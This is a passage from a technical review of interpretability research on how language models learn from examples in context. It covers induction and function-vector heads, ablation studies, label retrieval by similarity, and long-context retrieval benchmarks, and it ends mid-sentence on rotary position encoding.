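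The researchers intervened on the role representation. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last item of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts. At the same position in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means the model stores the rule in a form that works with new tokens.

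More varied training data gave much higher flip rates:

| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens limited to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Models trained on 200 prompts failed on new ones, so their flip rate is not very informative. The last row of the table is more informative. When every token had only one possible role in training, models still reached almost perfect accuracy on prompts of the same kind. They could do this by learning which tokens play which role. Such models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles. The comparison between 2 and 10 rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules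 also used examples with five items instead of three.

Diversity also affects when the mechanism forms, and in some cases this may be its main effect. Li and Webb measured most flip rates when a model first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training models with small vocabularies, the flip rates eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this rise took about 6.5 times as long as reaching high accuracy. Model size also mattered. On the same data, a much smaller model with two layers of two heads had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate.

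*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, a 2025 paper on small models, also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

Attention was unnecessary. Li and Webb trained a plain MLP that received all the tokens at once, and it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Its flip rates also fell as more tokens were limited to one role. Because the MLP has no separate vector for each position, they had to add the difference between the averages to its whole hidden state. The test is therefore less specific for this network, and shows that it represents the rule but not where or how.

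These findings support the first stage of the account by Yang and colleagues but suggest that the other two are only one solution among several. A model can infer a rule from an example and apply it without symbolic induction or retrieval heads, so success on the task, or even a high flip rate, is not evidence for the full circuit. In large pretrained models, the evidence for the later stages depends on the patching and ablation experiments. Li and Webb suspect that those stages require training on more varied rules, or on prompts that leave the rule uncertain. Their prompts contained only one example, so their models never had to combine evidence from several.

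### Addition that is off by one

When a rule is about repetition, a model can still copy its answer from the unfinished example. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a rule that models could not follow by copying, because the correct answer never appeared among the examples. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". All six models they tested learned to add the extra 1 to some extent, and their accuracy improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

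To find the circuit, Ye and colleagues compared a prompt with faulty sums and a prompt with the same sums done correctly. They used path patching in Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads, to find which heads move the answer from 7 back to 6 when they receive values from the correct prompt. This led to three groups:

1. Previous-token heads work at the answers in the examples. At the "=" in "1+1=", earlier layers have already prepared the usual answer, 2. The next token is 3. At that token, a previous-token head attends back to "=" and brings information about the expected answer forward. The position now has information about both the expected and the actual answer.
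2. Function induction heads work at the final "=". They attend to the answers in the examples, "3" and "5", and write "+1" into the residual stream.
3. Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, mostly attend to the current token and the start of the text. Ye and colleagues think that they combine the usual sum, 6, with the "+1" to produce 7.

Ye and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer and compared the model's intermediate predictions on the faulty and correct prompts. The predictions began to differ clearly only after layer 25, which supports the idea that the model first adds normally and then adjusts the sum.

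Parts of the account are still hypothetical. Path patching does not show how the model turns an expected 2 and an actual 3 into "+1". One of the six function induction heads is in layer 25, but the earliest listed previous-token head is in layer 29. Information cannot flow from a later layer to an earlier one, so this head must get its information another way.

### What do the function induction heads write?

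With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with outputs from the correct prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same with six random heads had little effect.

This replacement could have given the model an instruction to add normally. However, setting the six outputs to zero had the same result, as did replacing them with averages from correct sums. The model can therefore add without these heads, but it needs them to apply the unexpected step.

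To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output to a prompt with no arithmetic, such as "2=2, 3=". The model would normally answer 3. If the head writes "+1", the model should become more likely to answer 4.

No single head produced the complete function. For an input $x$, one head in layer 39 raised the logit of $x+1$, while another in layer 32 raised the logits of all digits greater than $x$. Ye and colleagues also included three weaker heads in this test, one of which lowered the logit of $x$ and another that of $x-1$. Together, the nine heads produced a clear shift from $x$ to $x+1$. When the examples showed correct addition, the combined effect of the same heads was instead to raise the logit of $x$ and lower that of $x-1$. They are therefore active in normal addition too, although the model does not need them for it.

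The circuit does not explain the whole behaviour. When Ye and colleagues disabled all heads outside their three groups, the circuit reproduced 78.4% of the difference between faulty and correct prompts. On average, this reduced model still gave the ordinary sum a logit 0.56 higher than the off-by-one answer, whereas the full model gave it one 1.26 lower. Adding six more heads raised the proportion reproduced to 89%. They also found signs that MLPs matter at several positions, but did not trace what the MLPs do.

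### Reusing the heads for other rules

Ye and colleagues removed the same six heads while the model performed four other tasks:

- adding numbers with answers that are two too high
- answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one
- replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet
- adding in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7

Accuracy fell substantially on all four tasks, and the model tended to do the ordinary version of the task instead. It kept some accuracy on the two tasks that used letters, so other heads must contribute to those. The heads' outputs also changed with the rule. One head mainly produced shifts of two, in either direction, and another had its clearest effects on shifts of one.

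Base-8 addition reveals a limit. Some sums have the same digits in base 8 and base 10, while others differ by 2 in the last digit. For example, 25+16 is 41 in base 10 but 43 in base 8. A model that has inferred only "add 2" must still work out when to do so. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts for each of three cases:

| Change needed to the base-10 answer | Example | Correct adjustment |
|---|---|---|
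| None | 60+16=76 | 93% |
| Last digit only | 25+16=43 | 14% |
| Both digits | 13+35=50 | 16% |

When the base-10 answer needed adjusting, the model usually left it unchanged. Without the six heads, it never adjusted the answer. The heads can therefore carry a simple shift, but they do not reliably carry the condition for applying it. All four tasks involve shifts, and the researchers do not claim that the same heads carry other kinds of functions.

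Path patching revealed similar groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, with small variations. In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, and none of them is among the ten strongest FV heads from an earlier study, which are in layers 9 to 16. This seems to conflict with the close match Yang and colleagues found between symbolic induction heads and FV heads. But Yang and colleagues scored both kinds of heads on the same task, while Ye and colleagues took their list of FV heads from research on single-step tasks, such as naming capitals. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads convey a task in much the same way as FV heads, but sit in later layers because the ordinary sum has to be computed first.

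### What is matched and what is carried

An induction circuit finds a useful earlier position and takes something from it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show that the search can be abstract even when the model copies an exact token. They gave three models (3 to 4 billion parameters each) example sentences with made-up labels. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo". Heads in middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. When the model has to label a new sentence, heads in later layers find the labels of sentences in the same class and copy them.

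Gao and Gao separated the search from the copying by patching keys and values at the label positions. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the values in the later layers of Qwen3-4B carried 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with one of the other class, most of the effect came through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed almost nothing.

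The circuits compare as follows:

| Circuit | How it selects an earlier position | What it carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | The token before it is the same as the current token | The token at that position |
| Sentence labels | Its sentence belongs to the same class | The label at that position |
| Symbolic induction | It has the corresponding place in an earlier example | The role of the item at that position |
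| Function induction | It follows an earlier "=" | The change from the expected answer to the actual one |

Function induction heads may search the context in the same way as exact induction heads. They attend from the final "=" to the tokens that followed earlier "=" signs, where an exact induction head would also attend. Patching could not show how the heads find these positions, because the faulty and correct prompts contain the same "=" signs.

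In ordinary induction, the previous-token heads feed the induction head's keys, but in the path-patching experiments of Ye and colleagues they affected the values of the function induction heads, which changed what those heads carried forward. A head could therefore find its target by exact matching and still pass on a rule, if earlier heads had already written the rule at that position.

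## Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

Researchers disagree about which attention heads let a model use the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Some argue for heads with high prefix-matching scores, and others argue for function-vector (FV) heads, which convey the demonstrated task. Both sides rely on ablations.

The dispute matters for the claim that models complete analogies by fuzzy induction. On that account, a model given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →" finds similar items earlier in the prompt and takes its answer from what followed them. If the model relies on FV heads instead, it uses the examples only to infer that it should give an opposite, and it produces "slow" from what it learned in training.

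### What a function vector does

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that carry a task from the examples to the new case. Their test has four steps:

1. They run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples of another prompt, so that "hot" might go with "short". The examples no longer show a consistent relation.
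3. They replace one head's output at the last token of the shuffled prompt with that head's average from the correct prompts.
4. They measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

For a head $h$, a task $t$, a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and a right answer $y$, the effect is

$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is its average over correct prompts. The mean of this effect over many prompts and tasks is the head's FV score.

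In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest scores. Most were in the early-middle layers. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The model then often performed the task without any examples:

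| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are average accuracies on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals. The researchers counted only cases that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores, not how good the model is at the tasks.

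The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector it writes "tous les jours".

A function vector is an average over prompts with many different words, so it cannot contain the answer to one particular case. Later layers have to compute that answer, which fits the finding that the vector has little effect when added late in the model. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers, although unembedding the one for capital cities gives names such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok". When Todd and colleagues built vectors that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the originals, accuracy on antonyms was 5%, compared with 48% for the original vector.

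Some function vectors can be added and subtracted. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers took the vector for "capital of the first country", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten worked examples. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where it was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the worked examples.

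Like induction heads, FV heads mostly attend from the last token to the answers in the examples, though only some of the ten FV heads in GPT-J attend like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. Like function induction heads, they could find the examples by exact matching and still carry forward a task instead of a token. This would fit the close match Yang and colleagues found between FV heads and symbolic induction heads, and the evidence that FV heads supply the target language in translation.

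### Removing induction heads

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova argue in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

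Most of their prompts asked for a made-up label. In the letter tasks, "Foo" marked sequences with a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" marked random sequences. In the word tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words. For instance, "grape shark" (fruit and animal) was "Foo", while "couch soldier" (furniture and profession) was "Bar". Llama-3-8B reached these accuracies:

| Task | Examples | Intact model | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
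|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (ABAB) | 10 | 91% | 60% | 52% | 80% |
| Recursion (ABBB) | 10 | 92% | 68% | 53% | 85% |
| Centre-embedding (ABCBA) | 10 | 80% | 53% | 51% | 72% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99% | 96% | 69% | 98% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78% | 55% | 41% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four, so removing 3% of the heads left accuracy on the letter tasks close to chance. InternLM2-20B also lost far more accuracy when induction heads were removed than when random heads were, though its losses were usually smaller.

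Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B reduced this benefit by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. In sentiment classification, the model became less accurate with examples than without them. A hate-speech dataset was the exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

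To test whether the heads match fuzzily, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place but blocked part of their attention. A token could no longer attend to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of its own category. For example, the name of a fruit could not attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. Blocking 3% of the heads this way lowered accuracy on word pairs with four labels from 78% to 45%, almost as much as removing the heads did. They conclude that induction heads use a fuzzy form of prefix matching.

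However, the block also covered exact matches. Every label follows a colon, so the final colon could no longer attend to any label. In the letter tasks, the researchers blocked only the tokens after earlier labels, line breaks and colons, and accuracy still fell steeply, from 91% to 59% on repetition. Losing access to the labels could explain the drop on word pairs, whether or not the heads match words by category.

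Removing induction heads also impairs few-shot learning in speech. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a model of text and speech built on Llama-2-7B, in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*. A single example is enough to teach the model to read a sentence aloud, but after they removed its top induction heads, it no longer learned from examples.

### Removing induction heads but keeping FV heads

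In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%.

The scores were nevertheless related. In most models, the top FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on FV scores. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes heads with unusually high FV scores. Removing random heads is a poor control because their FV scores are usually low.

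Yin and Steinhardt dealt with the problem by ablating "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept any in the top 2% for FV score, and when they removed FV heads, they kept the top 2% of induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to identify the FV heads.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads still caused a large drop. The gap between FV heads and induction heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model both mattered about equally.

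The result was different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much loss falls over the course of a text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing FV heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. Evidence that induction heads reduce loss later in a text is therefore weak evidence that they complete analogies.

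### Why the two studies disagree

The two sets of measurements are compatible, because Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed induction heads without sparing those with high function-vector (FV) scores. Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads only by prefix matching, so they may have removed some that also convey the task. If so, removing those heads did lower accuracy, but prefix matching may not be the reason they mattered. Their comparison with random heads from the same layers controls for the depth and number of heads removed but does not control for FV score.

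The two studies also use different tasks. The "Foo" and "Bar" prompts contain the answer, so the model only has to choose the right label, while tasks such as antonyms and capital cities usually require a word that is not in the prompt. Induction heads could matter more for made-up labels, because the model cannot know from training what "Foo" stands for. Ablation with exclusion on the made-up labels would show which explanation is right, but neither study reports it.

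Both scores can also miss fuzzy induction. A head that matches only by meaning may score low both on random tokens and as an FV head. If it retrieves "Foo" for half of the prompts and "Bar" for the other half, its average output promotes both labels equally and does not help the model choose between them. Conversely, a head that matches fuzzily and picks up information about the task would count as an FV head. The ablations by Yin and Steinhardt are therefore strong evidence against literal prefix matching as the main driver of few-shot accuracy on their tasks, but they do not rule out fuzzy induction.

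### Heads that change during training

Some FV heads start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed from FV heads into induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving as FV heads strengthened.

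They suggest two explanations. Induction could be a stepping stone that a model later replaces with a more effective mechanism. Or the heads could perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention serves more purposes. The first explanation does not account for the FV heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which removing FV heads with low induction scores still did great damage.

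Şahin and colleagues partly tested whether induction has to come first. Their model, trained with little incentive to copy verbatim, still learned few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. Strong copying therefore seems unnecessary for such tasks, although weaker copying may have helped.

In labelling tasks, models also learn exact copying before matching by meaning. Gao and Gao examined OLMo-2 models at several stages of training and found that the ability to copy repeated labels appeared first. The ability to choose a label by the class of its sentence appeared last, and the 1-billion-parameter model never acquired it.

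### Can training make a model rely more on induction?

A model's architecture can shift the balance between the two kinds of heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- a standard model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers
- a "grown" model that started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating four of its layers, after which the copies trained separately
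- a "looped" model that runs one block of eight layers twice, so that it applies 36 layers but has only 28 distinct ones

Duplicating layers also duplicates the induction heads in them. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the final grown model came from two heads in the original four layers.

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they removed a large share of the induction heads, few-shot scores fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Removing FV heads still lowered scores more in all three models. The experiment supports Yin and Steinhardt's ranking but also shows that induction heads can contribute to few-shot performance even when the top FV heads remain.

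The researchers also removed 9% of heads and measured the effect on loss at each position in a text. The harm from removing FV heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard one.

Training data can change induction scores without making a model depend on the heads. Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted short copying exercises into ordinary training text in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The exercises were frequent at first, then gradually disappeared. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two orders. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

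The researchers then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The table gives the relative change in the average score:

| Model size | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With copying exercises | −4.9% | +7.3% |
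| 0.5B | Natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | With copying exercises | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With copying exercises | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained only on natural text the most. In the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises made induction heads emerge in earlier layers, but the models relied on them less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several heads that can substitute for one another.

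Among the largest models, the one trained on natural text had both the higher early peaks in induction score and the greater reliance, so the same contrast does not appear. Results for the smallest models appear noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17% gain. The ablations also did not exclude FV heads, so it is unclear which function of the removed heads mattered. Still, the ablations show why a high prefix-matching score does not by itself establish that a model uses a head for few-shot tasks.

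### Retrieving labels by similarity

More direct evidence for fuzzy induction comes from sentence classification. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used six datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment and news topics, and normally gave four examples. Each example was a sentence followed by "Label:" and its label. They propose that the model works in three steps:

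1. It encodes the meaning of each sentence in the residual stream at the colon before the label.
2. Attention heads copy this encoding from the colon to the label.
3. At the final colon, other heads attend to labels whose copied encoding resembles that of the new sentence, and copy those labels.

This is the standard induction circuit, except that it uses a sentence's encoding in place of a token's identity. The heads in the second step act like previous-token heads, and those in the third step act like induction heads.

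To test the first step, Cho and colleagues used a simple classifier that assigns a vector to the class whose average vector is nearest. Given Llama 3 70B's vectors at the final colon, it identified the right class 83% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 66% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of learning from 256 labelled sentences, but its accuracy shows that the vectors there contain the information needed for a match.

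Many heads in the third step attend to labels without reliably favouring the correct ones. The researchers counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the labels was at least five times what an even spread over all tokens would give. More than half of these heads failed a similar test for attention to the correct labels. Averaged over all heads, attention hardly favoured the correct labels, though in some heads it clearly did. Comparing the full vectors directly, without any head's QK circuit, did not work well either. Similarity has to be measured on the features that matter for the task, and some of the heads that did this successfully differed between datasets.

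Cho and colleagues then blocked attention between particular positions in every layer of Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% with four examples:

| Change to the model or prompt | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | After blocking random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon cannot read the new sentence | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Labels cannot read the colons before them | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Final colon cannot read the labels | −10.2 | −0.1 |
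| Prompt contains no examples | −17.9 | – |

Cutting the final colon off from the labels removed only 57% of the benefit of having examples, so the model must also use the examples in other ways. For instance, the final colon can attend to earlier colons, where the model has already predicted a label for each example. The test shows that the prediction at the final colon depends on the labels, but not that heads select them by similarity.

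The small loss in the second row is hard to reconcile with the proposed second step. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced may explain why the loss is so small. In their models, heads carry the class directly from the words of each sentence to its label, and the block on colons would not stop this.

Gao and Gao found about 90 class-matching heads in Qwen3-4B, which they describe as induction heads that match on a class. Removing 20 of them reduced the correct label's lead in log-probability by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single class-matching head accounted for more than 0.09 nats, so researchers who remove only one or two could easily miss the role these heads play.

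Few-shot learning does not simply depend on the heads that score highest on repeated random text. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores raised the correct label's lead by about 1 nat. The removed heads had been keeping the class-matching heads' attention on the first token of the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova used the same labels, "Foo" and "Bar", and found the opposite effect in the larger Llama-3-8B. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the models and prompts differ, but they show that the role of high-scoring heads can vary even within a model family.

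Gao and Gao's circuit still relies partly on exact matching. Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 96% of the time with six. In early layers, 16 heads detect whether a label has already appeared, and their signal helps shift the class-matching heads' attention from the first token to the labels. The model thus uses exact repetition as a cue to start retrieving, and the sentence's class to choose the label.

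The class-matching heads also need information about the class of the new sentence. Two heads supply much of it at the last position, and Gao and Gao compare the output of these two heads to a function vector. The comparison is loose because the output depends on the particular sentence.

When the labels were words with a meaning of their own, such as "animal" and "food", only about half of the correct label's lead came from the examples. The rest came from the meaning of the label words, largely outside the retrieval circuit. Accuracy on ordinary classification tasks therefore measures more than retrieval.

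Retrieval by similarity can only return an answer that is already in the prompt, so it cannot by itself produce "slow" after "fast →" when "slow" is absent. To help with that answer, a head would have to retrieve the relation between the words in an example, and it would then probably count as an FV head by Todd and colleagues' test. The evidence for fuzzy induction is therefore good for tasks where the model chooses among labels in the prompt. For analogies that need a new word, the ablations favour FV heads, though some of these may find the examples through a fuzzy match.

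## Does matching by meaning work over long distances?

Most of the evidence for matching by meaning comes from short prompts, such as a list of ten words or a few labelled sentences. Many models can now process hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a relevant passage may lie far back among many others. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) studied where attention goes in ordinary prose and what models can retrieve from far back.

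### Where attention goes in a novel

Oskin ran Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads by its target. About 60% went to sinks, such as the marker at the start of the text, which absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. The rest was divided as follows:

| Target | Share of attention outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
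| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, with occurrences matched by a middle-layer vector | 1.7% |

Exact induction thus accounts for under 2% of this attention. This figure may understate its role, because it covers only the most recent earlier occurrence and even a little attention can determine a prediction. Few heads specialised in one target. The median head directed only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common target.

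Oskin also measured how attention depends on the length of a match. If the text ends in "the small boy" and an earlier passage reads "the small boy laughed", the match before "laughed" is three tokens long. Lift is the attention a token receives divided by the head's average attention at that distance. Across all heads, lift was 1.7 after a one-token match, 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. One head in layer 18 had lifts of 21, 176 and 147 for the same match lengths.

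This is partial-context matching in a model trained on real text, and broadly agrees with the soft-matching formula that D'Angelo and colleagues derived. The second matching token multiplied the average lift by 2.2, but further tokens multiplied it by only 1.2. If the formula applies, older tokens have smaller weights.

### Choosing among identical words

Oskin looked for heads whose attention helps to predict the model's next token. The test used a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that the heads attend to, and predicts the token that followed it. Oskin chose 16 heads using one half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were chosen both times. By their lifts, nine favour the token after a match, as induction heads do, and four favour the earlier occurrence itself.

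Adding the rule to a predictor based on word counts increased agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the latest occurrence instead added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and copying from the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens (the longest-suffix rule) added 0.8 to 1.0. Two looser rules, which compared word classes or used a learned similarity over the last eight tokens, did no better than the longest-suffix rule.

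The heads and the longest-suffix rule often picked different occurrences. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule applied, the heads were right and the suffix rule was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of these cases, the tokens before the two occurrences did not match at all. For example, at "to pay the", the heads attended to an earlier "to tell the" in the same scene, where the next word was "coach".

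Every candidate in this example is the word "the", so the heads cannot distinguish them by the current token, and "pay" does not match "tell". The heads must be using other information in the vectors, perhaps about the scene or the people in it. This suggests that they find exact matches for the current word and then select among them by content.

The evidence is behavioural, because Oskin did not ablate any heads. The rule shows that the heads' attention predicts the model's output, but other components could produce that output. Oskin also selected cases in which the suffix rule had failed, which favours occurrences with little overlap. The paper does not measure how common such occurrences are among all candidates. The analysis considered only repeats of the current token, so it could not detect a match between "doctor" and "physician". The chosen occurrences were mostly close, with a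 median distance of 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other.

### Asking by word and by description

To test longer distances, Oskin planted a seven-digit code in a long text, next to a word that identified it. Some questions used that word. Others described the thing it stood for without sharing any content word with the passage, as when a question about "the pet" refers to a passage about "the cat". The text also contained three decoys in the same format, and the prompt normally included a worked example. The models retrieved the code this often:

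| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | – | 17% | 75% |
| Description, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 89% | 94% | 94% |

At the longest distances, the models did worse with only a description than the 25% expected from picking one of the four codes at random. The larger model resolved descriptions over much longer distances, but it also failed by 128,000 tokens. Oskin did not test it between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens, so it is unclear at what distance it starts to fail.

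The exact-word lookup seems to happen when the model processes the repeated word. Oskin hid the planted passage from Mistral-7B until a chosen point in the question. The model retrieved the code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible just before the identifying word, and in none when it became visible just after. A description contains no repeated word where this lookup could start.

### Do current models share the weakness?

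The *NoLiMa* benchmark (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests models with a question about a single fact hidden in a long text, where the question and the fact share almost no words. For example, the fact is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of their short-text accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy fell much less when the question repeated words from the hidden fact.

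Small open models still do poorly at matching by meaning over long distances. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their average scores on NoLiMa, over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, ranged from 12% to 29%. The same models scored between 66% and nearly 100% on a test where the question contains the exact key to look up, even though the texts were up to twice as long.

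Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended part of NoLiMa to a million characters, or somewhat more than 200,000 tokens. One hidden fact is that Stuart has been vegan for years. A one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. A two-hop question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model must also know that brandade contains fish. The table compares accuracy in texts of 10,000 characters with accuracy in the longest texts tested:

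| Model | Longest text (characters) | One-hop, short → longest | Two-hop, short → longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,000,000 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,000,000 | 100% → 100% | 69% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 100% → 88% | 100% → 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,000,000 | 100% → 50% | 63% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 700,000 | 100% → 56% | 88% → 50% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 900,000 | 75% → 25% | 38% → 13% |

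So not all models have this weakness, but some recent ones still do. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer their developers' newest models, so stronger systems may also pass this test. Each figure is based on only 16 cases, built from four versions of two facts, so small differences mean little.

A model that scores perfectly at finding one hidden fact can still fail at other searches of long text. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick out the documents relevant to a question. Its first choice was right 95% of the time with 500 documents but only 16% of the time with 10,000. The questions may share words with the documents, so this test measures search among many candidates more than matching by meaning.

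Some developers address this weakness in training. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes current long-context models as still relying heavily on matching words, and adds reinforcement-learning tasks in which the question and the relevant passage share no keywords.

### Why would distance matter?

One proposed cause is rotary position encoding, which all three of Oskin's models use. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, called planes, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query and a key that are $\Delta$ tokens apart, the dot product is

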